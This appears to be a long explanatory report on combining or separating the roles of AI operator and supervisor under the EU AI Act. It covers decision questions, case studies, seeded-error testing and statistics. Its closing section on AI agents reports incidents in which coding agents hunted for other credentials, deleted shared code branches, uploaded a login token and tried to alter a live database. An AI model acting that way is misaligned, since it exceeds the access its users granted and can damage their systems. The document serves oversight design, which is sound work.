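Neither the AI Act nor any of these writers supplies a procedure for choosing between one person and two. The seven questions below turn their arguments, and the evidence on operators and second checks, into one. They lead to four outcomes:

| Outcome | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Combine | The operator can detect and stop every serious risk, has time to do so, and can watch the patterns too. Nobody needs to check the operator. |
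| Combine for real-time checks only, with a separate person above | The operator can deal with single outputs, but someone else has to watch the patterns or the operator's conduct. |
| Separate | A legal rule, a conflict of interest or a weakness that training can't fix rules out the operator, and someone else can act in time. |
| Do not deploy | Nobody can detect or stop a serious risk in time, or the organisation can't provide the people it needs. |

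Listing the risks and the kinds of decision the system makes is a useful first step, because one person may be able to hold both roles for some decisions but not for others. The benefits agency might let caseworkers supervise the rankings they use but appoint someone else to check letters that stop a person's payments.

One person will probably rarely hold both roles in full in high-risk uses. Holding both roles suits someone like a self-employed bookkeeper whose AI tool sorts receipts. The bookkeeper sees every receipt, can compare the totals with the bank statement, and has weeks to correct a mistake before filing the accounts.

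"Do not deploy" can apply to a single function, or last only until the organisation has trained someone. Before choosing it, the organisation should consider what people would do without the system. If an exhausted employee would otherwise sort claims by hand, an imperfectly supervised tool may be safer.

### 1. Does the law require two people?

This question comes first because its answer can immediately settle part of the matter. According to the commentary *EU AI Act human oversight*, the AI Act requires a specific number of people only for remote biometric identification, which needs a two-person check. The provider's instructions or sector rules may require more.

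Technical standards may eventually help, but most aren't ready. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists one published harmonised standard, on quality management for providers. The others, including the one on human oversight, were still in development.

Even where the two-person check applies, both people may be operators, so the organisation still has to answer the other questions. If a rule requires a check by someone independent of the operator, a separate person has to do that check. An organisation that can't provide such a person can't lawfully use the system for that purpose.

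### 2. Who can detect each listed risk?

Next to each risk, the organisation should write the name of a person who will receive the warning signs and can interpret them. An operator can usually be that person for single wrong outputs, but seldom for drift, unfairness between groups or the operator's own misuse of the system.

Some risks may have no name beside them. Manheim and Homewood treat the ability to detect failures as the one thing every form of oversight needs. They add that another reviewer may catch an error the first missed through ordinary human fallibility, but that more review of the same sort won't help if the first lacked the understanding to recognise that kind of failure. A second caseworker is therefore a reasonable safeguard against a slip by the first, but not against a software fault that no caseworker would recognise.

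Better data or training may fill the gap. If it can't, and the risk is serious, the organisation should not deploy the system for that use.

### 3. Is there time to call someone else?

A second person can prevent harm only if:

time from first sign to harm > time to reach the person + time to understand the problem + time to act

Suppose a colleague takes three minutes to answer a call, two to understand the problem and one to stop the output. They can't prevent harm that occurs within six minutes, so the operator must be able to stop the output alone. That makes the operator a real-time supervisor, even if the organisation formally assigns that role to someone else. The alternative is to have a second person watch constantly, like the second person in Uber's test cars. Nobody would need to call them, but they would still need time to understand the problem and act.

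Some harm happens too fast for anyone to react. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel injection, which works too quickly for a person to monitor, so engineers set its limits in advance. Baum and Laux count this kind of limit as a form of human involvement if people can revise it based on how the system behaves. For instance, a benefits agency could cap the amount its system may reclaim from anyone without approval. If no limit would contain the harm and nobody can react in time, the decision is not to deploy the system.

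If the outputs can wait until the afternoon, lack of time is not a reason to have the operator also supervise. Separating the roles matters less when the organisation can easily undo a mistake, but that judgement should include the harm to the person affected. An agency can easily send a missing payment three weeks late, but by then the claimant may have fallen behind on the rent.

### 4. Does the operator meet the four conditions?

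The operator needs power, knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions while doing the task. A caseworker who can spot a bad ranking in a training session may miss one when twelve people are in the waiting room.

*EU AI Act human oversight* suggests a good test of power. If a manager reviews each override as an exception, the person who made it does not really have authority.

Baum and Laux supply a test for knowledge elsewhere in their paper, where they ask whether a person could reach the same judgement by independent means. A judge who sees a risk score can still weigh it against the facts of the case. Their harder example is an intensive care clinician who has used a warning system for so long that it has changed how they recognise danger. The clinician can override the system, but may do so using ideas that came from it.

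A manager can ask whether the operator could still judge a typical case with the system switched off. If not, the operator needs an independent benchmark, or the organisation needs a supervisor who did not learn the work from the same tool.

When a condition isn't met, the organisation can often fix this by giving the operator training, authority or shorter shifts. If it can't, it should separate the roles, provided someone else could step in before the harm occurs. If only the operator would have time to step in, and the operator isn't able to, the organisation should not deploy the system.

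### 5. Is the operator's own conduct, or a reward for speed, part of the risk?

Operators develop habits, so their conduct is nearly always part of the risk. The organisation has to decide whether checks by someone more senior are enough. If it worries that caseworkers will gradually stop reading the files, someone who samples their decisions can notice and correct this.

Review by a superior comes too late if the operator gains by approving doubtful outputs. A caseworker who earns a bonus for each closed claim, for example, has a conflict of interest in every decision. The agency should either change the bonus or give the real-time checks to someone else.

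People can be rewarded for speed without being paid for it. If a caseworker who overrides the tool has to stay late to finish the day's files, the caseworker has an incentive to accept its rankings. A separate supervisor with a daily quota has the same incentive.

### 6. Is there time to review?

Suppose a system produces 400 outputs a day, and a proper check takes 90 seconds:

400 × 90 seconds = 36,000 seconds = 10 hours

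An operator with two spare hours can review 80 of the 400 outputs. Reviewing all of them in that time would leave only 18 seconds for each.

Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple measure of what such a review achieves: coverage × detection × remediation. Coverage is the share of outputs that someone checks, detection is the share of errors they notice, and remediation is the share of those errors that they put right. If the operator notices 80 percent of errors, as in the example of 10,000 decisions, and corrects all of them, the result is:

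0.20 × 0.80 × 1.00 = 0.16

So the operator prevents 16 percent of the errors. If 2 percent of the outputs are wrong, there are eight errors a day:

| Arrangement | Review time | Outputs reviewed | Errors caught, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator, 80 outputs at random | 2 hours | 80 | 1.3 |
| One operator, 80 doubtful outputs that contain half the errors | 2 hours | 80 | 3.2 |
| Five operators with two spare hours each | 10 hours | 400 | 6.4 |

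Choosing the doubtful outputs for review more than doubles the number of errors caught, but it depends on knowing where errors are likely. The operator should still review some outputs at random, or errors in unexpected places will never be found.

These figures don't include the time spent handling flagged outputs. If the operator also flags 5 percent of correct outputs by mistake, they will flag about 6.5 percent of everything they review. At ten minutes per flag, the average review takes 2.15 minutes instead of 1.5. The operator can then review only about 56 outputs in two hours, and reviewing all 400 would take more than 14 hours.

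The organisation also has to decide what happens to outputs that nobody has reviewed. If they take effect anyway, the operator is only doing a spot check, which falls well short of the validation that AESIA recommends. If the system holds them for approval, the backlog grows by 320 a day and reaches 1,600 after a five-day week, and the operator will be under heavy pressure to approve them without a proper review.

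An organisation in this position can add reviewers, reduce the number of outputs or limit the system to cases that take less time to check. Checking a sample of outputs may be enough if errors do little harm and are easy to reverse. If errors are serious and none of these options is practical, the organisation should not deploy the system.

The calculation assumes that reviewing comes on top of the operator's other work. A radiologist who reads every scan anyway should count only the extra time spent checking the AI's findings. Either way, the employer should measure the time on real cases and on a busy day, since operators tend to run out of spare time when the number of outputs rises.

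### 7. Who watches the patterns over many cases?

The supervisor should be a named person with time for the job. The operator can fill this role if they receive figures for the whole office and know how to read them. But when one operator makes most of the decisions, the figures mix the system's errors with the operator's, and the operator has to work out whether the fault is the system's or their own.

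In most cases, then, the organisation will need a separate person above the operator. Baum and Laux recommend this because it restores some of the distance that the operator lacks. This works only if that person is independent enough to report bad news.

If nobody takes the job, the two roles are fully combined in practice. That may be acceptable for the bookkeeper, but it is a reason to delay using a system that ranks thousands of claimants.

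The organisation should ask the questions again when it uses the system in a new way. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car that relies on a passenger to take over in heavy rain. If the owner starts sending children to school in it, nobody on board can supervise the car, even though the car itself has not changed.

### Three cases

The appendices to Gaube and colleagues' paper describe three uses in enough detail to apply the questions to them. Different members of the team wrote these descriptions to test the team's template, so the answers here are judgements based on the facts in the descriptions.

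| | Hiring | Air traffic control | Automated insulin delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people required by law? | Not by the AI Act | Depends on aviation rules | Not by the AI Act; check the device's instructions |
| Who can detect the risks? | Manager for single applicants; technician for groups | Controller for single suggestions; shift supervisor across sectors | Patient for single doses; clinician for recurring errors |
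| Time to call someone? | Yes | Seldom in a conflict between aircraft | Often not |
| Four conditions met? | Probably, with enough training on the tool | Yes, unless overloaded | Yes, while awake and well |
| Conduct or speed a risk? | Yes, pressure to hire quickly | Partly, pressure to avoid delays | Partly, errors in estimating meals |
| Time to review? | Doubtful with many applicants | Only if traffic allows | Usually, but alarms can wear people out |
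| Who watches patterns? | Technician | Shift supervisors and engineers | Clinicians and the manufacturer |

In each case, it is best for one person to hold both roles only for real-time checks, with separate people at the levels above. Each arrangement has a weakness that could change this conclusion.

### Hiring

An interview invitation can usually wait a day, so the employer could ask someone else to check the scores. The argument for letting the hiring manager check them depends on the manager being able to hear that a transcript is wrong and judge the applicant without the score.

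The main argument against letting the manager hold both roles is the pressure to hire quickly. The manager is responsible for filling jobs quickly and successfully, and time to hire is one of the outcomes listed for the task. According to the appendix, a faulty evaluation may also go unnoticed because there are many applicants and little time. If 400 people apply, 90 seconds each might be enough to look at the warnings about sound quality and transcription errors, but listening to a ten-minute interview with each of them would take about 67 hours.

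The manager will therefore have to choose which recordings to hear. Some should come from applicants with low scores, because transcription errors can lower a score and a busy manager has little reason to look at the bottom of the list. If the employer won't allow time for this or relax the pressure to hire quickly, it should assign the checks to a recruiter who isn't responsible for filling the job.

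Above the manager, the danger is that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other, as the team found when it filled in the template. The team doesn't say which two, but the technician and the compliance officer are likely candidates. Each can stop the scoring or send the others a warning instead, so both could send warnings and appear responsible while the system keeps scoring applicants.

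The employer can avoid this by giving each step to one person. For instance, the technician could be responsible for stopping the scoring when the gap between groups passes an agreed limit, and the compliance officer could decide when to restart it. The manager could ignore a doubtful score without waiting for either of them.

### Air traffic control

An air traffic controller has to be both operator and supervisor because there is too little time to divide the roles. The controller's AI tools predict flight paths, warn of possible collisions and recommend ways to avoid them. A recommendation that solves one conflict can create another, and the aircraft keep moving while people discuss it, so the controller must be able to reject it alone.

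The tools also forecast traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, which leaves controllers time to consult the shift supervisor, a senior colleague who watches several sectors of airspace. A control centre could reasonably let controllers supervise the collision tools alone but have the shift supervisor check the forecasts.

Controllers are highly trained, and they can check the AI's predictions against radar and flight strips, the records they keep of each flight. However, workload can leave them too little time to do this. They can't postpone handling aircraft, but the shift supervisor can split a busy sector so that each controller has less to do. If controllers still had no time to judge the recommendations, adding a colleague who only watched the AI would not solve the problem. The centre would have to accept less traffic or stop using the tool in busy periods.

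The appendix lists unclear responsibilities between controllers and their supervisors as one way that oversight could fail, but it is itself unclear about who can switch a system off. According to one passage, both controllers and supervisors can disable a malfunctioning system, but according to another, supervisors decide whether to switch systems on or off. A controller who remembered only the second rule might lose time asking for permission. One solution would be to let controllers immediately switch off a tool in their own sector, as long as they tell the supervisor and the neighbouring controllers, and to leave decisions about the whole centre to the supervisor.

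Shift supervisors also test the AI's performance and look for errors common to several sectors. They are likely to put this off on a busy shift, so the centre should give them separate time for it or assign it to someone not on duty in the control room.

### Automated insulin delivery

AESIA and Gaube et al. both use an insulin pump as an example, but they assign the supervision to different people. In AESIA's version, the system proposes the next dose, and a doctor has to validate or adjust it before the patient takes it. In Gaube et al.'s version, the patient supervises the pump in real time, and clinicians review the data every three months.

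The two examples involve different devices. Gaube and colleagues' pump adjusts the background supply of insulin by itself, even at night, and relies on the patient mainly for mealtime doses and corrections. If it made an adjustment every five minutes, or 288 a day, a doctor who spent 90 seconds on each would need more than seven hours a day for a single patient. AESIA's recommendation makes sense for a slower device whose proposals can safely wait for a doctor, but it would defeat the purpose of a pump that adjusts insulin by itself.

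Patients are in many ways ideal supervisors because they know their own symptoms and meals and have a strong interest in getting the right dose. They can also check the sensor's reading with a finger-prick test, which gives them the kind of independent benchmark that Baum and Laux recommend.

But too much insulin can cause a seizure or loss of consciousness, leaving the patient unable to correct the most serious error. The patient also can't supervise while asleep. Combining the roles is therefore safe only with safeguards such as dose limits, alarms that wake the patient, and a relative or carer who can respond. For someone who lives alone and sleeps through alarms, the doctor would have to weigh the risks of using the automatic function at night against those of managing without it.

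Sometimes the operator is not the patient. Parents may run the pump for a young child, and a school nurse may supervise it during the day. Each must meet the four conditions and know when their turn begins. Otherwise the parents may assume the nurse is watching the alarms while the nurse assumes the parents are following them on a phone.

Clinicians have to look for errors that the patient can't easily see. A patient who regularly underestimates the carbohydrates in a meal may blame the pump for the high blood sugar that follows, and only the records of many meals will show the cause. A review every three months is slow for this purpose, because a problem that starts the day after an appointment could continue until the next one unless the patient calls or a safety incident prompts an earlier review.

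## Running and testing a combined role

Someone who both uses and supervises an AI system has to judge work that is partly their own. An organisation can't remove that difficulty, but it can give the person some distance from the system, enough time and a quick way to get help. Most of these safeguards are based on argument and past failures, and few trials have tested them, so the organisation also has to test its own arrangement.

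### A separate supervisor for patterns and compliance

Baum and Laux suggest backing up a combined role with an independent person at a higher layer. In the benefits office, the caseworker would still correct individual rankings, and a colleague outside the casework team would check a sample of the logs for patterns.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, gives 10 percent of the logs as an example sampling rate. The sample should include different kinds of outcome, so the colleague would look at claims from the bottom of the list as well as the top. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), also says organisations should record the sample size, the target accuracy and the error rate they will tolerate.

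Suppose the office makes 400 decisions a day, the tool gets eight wrong, and the caseworker catches six of those. Checking a 10 percent sample at 90 seconds per decision takes the colleague an hour a day. On average, the sample will contain one error that the caseworker missed per five-day week. That is far too few to protect individual claimants, but over three months the colleague could see about 13, which may be enough to notice that most of them involve irregular incomes.

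Baum and Laux argue for this safeguard but offer no trial of it. The safeguard also depends on the colleague looking, which Uber's supervisors in Tempe rarely did.

### Judging the case before seeing the AI's output

An operator can record a judgement before looking at the AI's output and make the final decision afterwards. The output can't influence the first judgement, and the organisation can later check how often the AI changed the operator's mind and whether those changes were for the better.

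The experiment on ear diseases followed this order. When the AI disagreed with the clinicians, they still gave up about four in five of their own diagnoses, and were usually right to do so. Recording a judgement doesn't make people stick to it, though the experiment can't show whether the clinicians would have deferred even more if they had seen the AI's recommendation first.

The main drawback of this method is time, since the operator has to do the whole task before getting any help. The method also makes no sense for some tools. For example, if a tool ranks 300 files by urgency to save a caseworker from reading them all, having the caseworker judge every file first would defeat its purpose.

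It takes less work to hide the output for only a sample of cases, perhaps one in ten. The EDPS checklist similarly includes periodic tests of how operators decide without the system. Working unaided also gives operators some practice, which may help prevent a loss of skill.

### Showing disagreement with an independent benchmark

Baum and Laux also suggest showing operators where their judgement differs from an independent benchmark, such as a simple rule, a separate measurement or the opinion of a colleague who hasn't seen the AI's output. For example, the benefits office might have a rule that any claimant with no income and an eviction notice is urgent. If the tool puts such a claim near the bottom and the caseworker leaves it there, the caseworker gets a message to look again.

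An AI system's own confidence score is not an independent benchmark, because a badly calibrated system may give its highest scores to wrong outputs. The EDPS checklist still recommends showing these scores, and they can help an operator choose what to check. Explanations can also mislead operators. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

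Benchmarks can produce too many alerts. If one disagrees with 10 percent of 400 daily decisions, the office gets 40 alerts a day, and caseworkers will soon learn to dismiss them. If the benchmark is a second AI model that learned from the same data, it may also repeat the first model's mistakes. Baum and Laux don't report a trial of benchmarks, so an office should first try one on old cases and count how many of its alerts would have been useful.

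### Protecting review time from production targets

The EDPS checklist includes a maximum workload per shift, "cool-down" periods for people who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions, and a rule that operators should do no other tasks while overseeing a system.

Taken literally, that last EDPS rule would forbid most combined roles, such as that of a radiologist who corrects the AI's findings while reading the scan. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, by contrast, mentions combining oversight with other tasks as a way to relieve monotony. Boredom and the distraction that the EDPS rule guards against are both real dangers. A reasonable compromise is to let the operator check individual outputs as part of the task, but to set aside separate time for anything that needs undivided attention, such as reviewing the week's overrides.

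The organisation also has to lower its targets. A caseworker who handles 30 claims in a seven-hour day spends 14 minutes on each. If the office adds 42 minutes of review a day, the target has to fall to 27. If it stays at 30, the caseworker will probably cut the reviews short, because the manager counts claims.

The evidence comes mainly from places that got this wrong. The Polish advisers who could in theory override the job-seeker algorithm had excessive workloads and obstructive managers. Time pressure can also make automation bias worse, according to a 2017 paper by Cummings that the EDPS cites. Neither source specifies how many minutes are enough, so the office has to time its own cases.

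### Escalation without a manager's approval

Operators who suspect a systemic problem need to be able to act without first convincing anyone else. The EDPS checklist calls for "stop-the-line" authority, a formal right to pause the whole system in such cases without risk of reprisal. A manager with production targets is a poor choice to control that right, because every pause makes the targets harder to meet.

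In the benefits office, the procedure might work like this:

1. A caseworker who doubts a single ranking ignores it and records why.
2. If several rankings look wrong in the same way, the caseworker pauses the tool for the whole office. Staff then take claims in order of arrival.
3. An alert goes directly to a named supervisor outside the casework team, or to a deputy. The caseworker's manager gets a copy but can't cancel the pause.
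4. The supervisor replies within an hour. If nobody replies, the tool stays off.
5. The supervisor decides when to restart the tool and records the reason.

The fourth step matters because people miss messages. If the tool kept running until someone replied, an unread alert would have no effect.

An unnecessary pause disrupts work. At 50 claims an hour, a one-hour pause leaves 50 claims unranked, which the office can probably tolerate. In air traffic control, switching off a tool for a whole centre could be dangerous, so a controller's right to stop it should cover only their own sector. The ICO suggests agreeing in advance on a fallback and how long it can replace the system while developers fix the fault.

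Operators may still hesitate because, according to the EDPS, some fear the consequences of overriding a system that turns out to have been right. The organisation should therefore accept some mistaken pauses as normal. If it demands an explanation only when a pause proves unnecessary, staff will learn to wait until they are certain. A drill twice a year would show whether people know how to pause the tool and whether anyone answers.

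### Logging the proposal and the decision

AESIA recommends that the system record both the action it proposed or carried out and the action the responsible person finally took. The ICO also expects a record of why people override AI decisions. In a combined role, a few more entries are useful:

| Entry | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Operator's first judgement, if recorded | Whether the AI changed the operator's mind |
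| System's proposal and version number | What the operator saw, and whether an update changed the outputs |
| Final decision and a short reason | Where the operator and the system differ, and why |
| Time the output appeared and time of the decision | Whether there was time for a real check |
| Later outcome, such as an appeal or a second scan | Who was right |

The last entry is the hardest to get. Without it, the log records disagreements but not who was right. Outcomes can also arrive late. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is much too short for breast screening, where a missed cancer may take two years to appear. An organisation that keeps personal data for longer needs a good reason and a fixed end date.

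If developers use corrections to retrain the system, one caseworker's bad habits may reappear in everyone's rankings. The ICO expects organisations to have controls against this, including a way to review or overturn a single "rogue" reviewer's decisions.

A log also can't show whether a reviewer agreed after careful thought or automatically, because both leave the same entry. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes early ICO guidance that organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agreed with an AI system and couldn't show that they had really assessed its outputs, because the law might treat their decisions as solely automated.

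### What the job itself needs

In the workshops on checking an AI system's marking, most of the twelve participants began by marking the answers themselves. One knew that the task was to oversee the AI, but fell back into old habits because the answers looked like an ordinary exam. These participants only had to supervise. Someone in a combined role still has to do the old job too, so they are probably even more likely to forget to supervise.

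The researchers identified from the discussions that people needed a clear understanding of their role, insight into how the AI worked, a meaningful contribution to make, and contact with others. One participant set out to protect students from failing because of an AI error, and had a better experience than the rest of the group. An employer could apply this by telling caseworkers which mistakes hurt claimants most and when an override helped someone.

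The participants' paper designs for a better interface included filters for borderline cases, confidence scores and reminders to take a break. One group added a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers, mainly for fun. In an office, a shared list of odd outputs could also help people notice patterns they would miss on their own.

Two groups removed the button for accepting or rejecting each mark and kept only the one for finishing the whole task, so that they would stop re-marking everything. This conflicts with AESIA's advice that a person should usually validate every action of a high-risk system. It could also cause legal trouble in the UK. According to *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the ICO's draft guidance counts human involvement as meaningful only if a human assesses every decision about a person,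 so occasional spot checks aren't enough. Removing the button therefore suits a tool that sorts files for a caseworker to read anyway, but not one that stops people's payments.

Some of what people want may make them worse supervisors. Participants liked the idea of an AI that behaved like a colleague, and one group designed a dancing penguin. The researchers warn that a human-like AI could increase bias. One participant also felt safer sharing responsibility for the outcome, which is risky in a supervisor. The workshops covered one marking task, and nobody measured whether the new designs helped people find more errors.

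### Checklists and empirical tests

An organisation can examine a combined role by checking that the right measures are in place or by testing whether the person catches errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes these approaches as two ends of a range.

A checklist turns legal requirements into items that an auditor can tick off, such as whether the supervisor has received adequate training, whether the supervisor knows about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) pairs the Act's oversight requirements with checks of this kind, such as confirming that an audit trail exists. Checklists require few resources, and different auditors can use the same one.

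An organisation can tick every item on a checklist and still have ineffective oversight. The Polish advisers, for example, could have ticked "authority to override". It is also hard to know when a checklist is complete, because someone can always add another skill or a stricter limit on working hours.

In an empirical test, supervisors monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice wrong outputs, intervene when they should and override correctly. Researchers can also compare two designs, such as different kinds of explanation. The test directly measures how well people supervise, which is what the organisation wants to know, but it requires people who can design studies and interpret the results, and the findings may not apply to another task. Langer et al. leave open how often to repeat the test, for example after an update or a change of staff.

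Both methods make it hard to assess things such as whether an output is fair, which has no single right answer, or whether someone understands an AI system's limits, which has no simple measure. Langer and colleagues add that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, and an organisation could always argue afterwards that it had chosen the best one available.

They suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an empirical test when a checklist gives an unclear result. For a combined role, waiting for an unclear result probably means testing too late. An operator who rubber-stamps the system's outputs would also produce a clear result on paper, so a high-risk system needs at least a small test even if every item on the checklist is ticked. The checklist is still useful for things a test can't measure, such as whether the operator earns a bonus for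 speed.

Such tests seem to be rare. According to *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of AI tools for investigators, human oversight is the most often proposed and least evaluated part of responsible AI in that field. The only directly relevant evidence it found came from ten expert reviewers, who judged deceptive reports about cyber threats genuine about as often as authentic ones. Ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but a checklist would not have revealed the problem.

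### Seeded errors in a test environment or in live work

The most direct test is to insert wrong outputs on purpose and see whether the operator notices. AESIA proposes a "forced error" mode for this, which the provider builds into the system and the deployer uses before release and in training. In AESIA's example, an insulin system suggests an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice, mark the suggestion as wrong and enter the correct dose, so the test covers correcting the error as well as noticing it.

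AESIA wants this mode to work only in test environments, because a seeded error in live use could cause a real one. In airport security, however, software occasionally adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a bag while screeners are checking real luggage. The screener then learns that the weapon or bomb was a test, whether or not they spotted it, and can look at the bag again without the added picture.

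Live tests measure how people work on an ordinary day. Someone in a training room expects errors and has no queue of people waiting, so a test there may overstate how well they do on the job. Live tests also build up results over months without taking anyone off the job, and they may help people stay attentive. People who search images tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, and seeded errors make targets more common.

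A test environment allows harsher tests because mistakes there don't endanger anyone. A hospital can seed a missed brain bleed, for example, and include enough errors to give a precise result. Staff also don't have to wonder whether a strange output is real, whereas in live work an operator might approve a real error, thinking it was a test.

Airports can test screeners during live work because the test weapon exists only on the screen. A wrong ranking attached to a real claim would delay a family's money, so the benefits office could instead insert fictional claims and withdraw them before anyone paid out. This is easier when outputs require approval, because the software can intercept a seeded error after the operator clicks "approve". If outputs take effect unless someone stops them, a seeded error could do so before the software withdraws it.

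The EDPS checklist takes a middle position. It includes regularly testing operators with "red team" anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly they respond, but only where the test won't harm individuals or the operators' performance. The ICO lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option. The wording is unclear, but the aim seems to be to check whether reviewers disagree with the AI when they should.

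For most high-risk systems, it makes sense to use dangerous errors only in the test environment and to limit live tests to harmless errors that the software can reliably withdraw. Either way, staff should know that tests take place, but not when.

### What 48 out of 60 shows

Suppose an organisation requires its operators to catch at least 75 percent of errors. It seeds 60 errors and an operator catches 48, or 80 percent. This looks like a pass, but the operator may have been lucky. The Wilson formula gives a range of true catch rates that fit the result:

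(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.80, n is 60, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval, which runs from about 68 to 88 percent. Since 75 percent lies inside the interval, the test hasn't shown whether the operator meets the requirement. Someone whose long-run rate is 75 percent would catch 48 or more of the 60 errors on about 23 percent of such tests.

To show that an operator meets the requirement, the whole interval has to lie above 75 percent:

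| Seeded errors | Catches needed | Chance of passing for someone who really catches 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 52 (87%) | 44% |
| 120 | 100 (83%) | 74% |
| 290 | 232 (80%) | 99% |

A test with 60 errors would therefore fail more than half of the people who catch 85 percent of errors. The organisation could add more errors, or accept weaker proof where mistakes do little harm. It shouldn't let people keep retaking the test until they pass. If the pass mark were 45 out of 60, someone who really catches 70 percent of errors would pass about one test in four, but would have about a two in three chance of passing at least once in four attempts.

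A test that includes more errors takes longer. If one output in ten is wrong, a test with 60 errors needs 600 outputs, which takes 15 hours at 90 seconds each. At a more realistic rate of one in fifty, it needs 3,000 outputs and 75 hours. The organisation could spread the test over several months or pool the results of a team, but a pooled result can hide one person who misses nearly every error.

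The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. Testing with sixty versions of the same mistake shows little more than whether the operator knows about that mistake. Past complaints and incidents are a good source of varied errors, particularly ones that an operator missed.

### Counting false alarms as well

The catch rate alone can't show whether the operator is good at telling right from wrong. Suppose the 600 outputs in the test include 540 correct ones, and two operators both catch 48 of the 60 errors:

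| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 48 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Correct outputs flagged | 27 of 540 (5%) | 216 of 540 (40%) |
| Sensitivity (d') | About 2.5 | About 1.1 |
| Share of flags that are right | 64% | 18% |

Operator B would raise more flags than anyone reviewing them could handle. The organisation should therefore set both a required catch rate and a limit on false alarms before the test. It should also have an expert check any flagged outputs that were thought to be correct before counting them as false alarms, since some may contain errors nobody had noticed.

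### Signs that the roles should be split

An operator who passes the test may not be a good supervisor several months later. The organisation should decide in advance which changes would make it review the arrangement, because a manager who has saved a salary by combining the roles will be slow to notice those changes.

A falling override rate is one sign, but only if the outputs haven't improved. Suppose that in January the tool gets 20 of 400 rankings wrong each day and the caseworker overrides 18 rankings. By June, the caseworker overrides only six a day. If the separate supervisor's sample shows that the tool now makes fewer mistakes, the drop is good news. If the tool still gets about 20 wrong, at least 14 errors a day are getting through. The supervisor can tell the difference only because the log contains the tool's original proposals.

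The EDPS checklist includes override frequency among its performance measures. Making it a target would encourage people to override correct outputs to look busy. If the rate is constantly high, the organisation should fix the system or switch it off rather than hire another supervisor, because the EDPS advises against using a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly.

Another sign is that reviews become too short for the reviewer to have read the case. If nobody can read a claim in under a minute and the typical approval takes eight seconds, the caseworker isn't reading the claims. An average across all decisions can hide this, so an employer should time approvals and rejections separately. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes hiring managers who weighed up the successful candidates but rejected low scorers with a click, and the ICO treats those rejections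 as solely automated decisions. Times can also mislead because experienced people can be quick on easy cases and anyone can leave a file open to look thorough. Planting a few errors to see whether the reviewer catches them is a useful check.

If reviews are short because there is too much work, a separate supervisor with the same workload will rush too, so the organisation should first restore the review time. If the operator still approves outputs without reading them, someone else should take over the real-time checks.

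Complaints may also reveal errors that nobody flagged. For each such error, the organisation should find out whether the operator could have seen the problem. If the screen didn't show the necessary information, the operator needs better data. If it did and the operator repeatedly missed the problem, the case for splitting the roles is much stronger. A lack of complaints proves little, because many people don't know that an AI system played a part in the decision about them or how to appeal.

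A major update calls for a review even if nothing has gone wrong. The EDPS notes that a change in a system's logic can make earlier training obsolete. AESIA recommends paying special attention to new releases, whether they change the data, for example to cover a new illness, or the model. An operator who has learned where the old version fails may look for errors in the wrong places and trust the new version where it is weak.

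Splitting the roles temporarily is a sensible precaution after such an update. For the first few hundred cases, a second person could judge the outputs without seeing the operator's decisions, while the organisation collects examples of the new version's mistakes. It can then use those examples to retrain the operator and run a new seeded-error test. If the operator still can't recognise the new mistakes, the second person should stay.

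## When the person directing AI agents also supervises them

An AI agent is a system that carries out many steps by itself, such as running code, searching the web and sending messages. The person who gives an agent a task usually also decides what it may access, watches its progress and accepts the result. An employee who starts using an agent therefore becomes both operator and supervisor by default, often before anyone has considered whether one person should hold both roles.

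The developer partly determines how much is left for the person to do. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sorts agents by the user's role, from operator to observer. It argues that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy instead of letting it grow with the agent's abilities.

### One coding task, step by step

Suppose an analyst in the benefits office wants a weekly chart of rankings by type of income, to see whether the tool is pushing some claims down the list. The analyst asks a coding agent to write the program.

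| What the analyst does | Role |
|---|---|
| Describes the chart and which claims to include | Operating |
| Lets the agent read a copy of the claims data, but not the live database | Supervising |
| Chooses between two designs that the agent proposes | Operating |
| Approves the installation of a charting package | Operating; also supervising if the analyst checks that the package is safe |
| Sees the agent searching for a password to the live database and stops it | Supervising |
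| Explains that a claimant with two incomes belongs under the larger one | Operating |
| Compares the chart with 20 claims counted by hand | Both |
| Accepts the program and sends the chart to a manager | Operating |
| Reads the log to see what else the agent did | Supervising |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that failed to log in partway through a task and looked for other credentials instead of asking. Other agents in the company's incident log deleted shared code branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database. In each case the agent was trying to help but went further than the user intended.

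The analyst could deliver the chart on time without setting access limits, monitoring the work or keeping a log. Nobody would notice unless something went wrong, so supervising is easier to neglect than directing.

### What changes when an agent takes hundreds of steps

An agent's work is harder to check than the single ranking a caseworker reviews, because there is more of it and it arrives faster. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The typical stretch lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 percent grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

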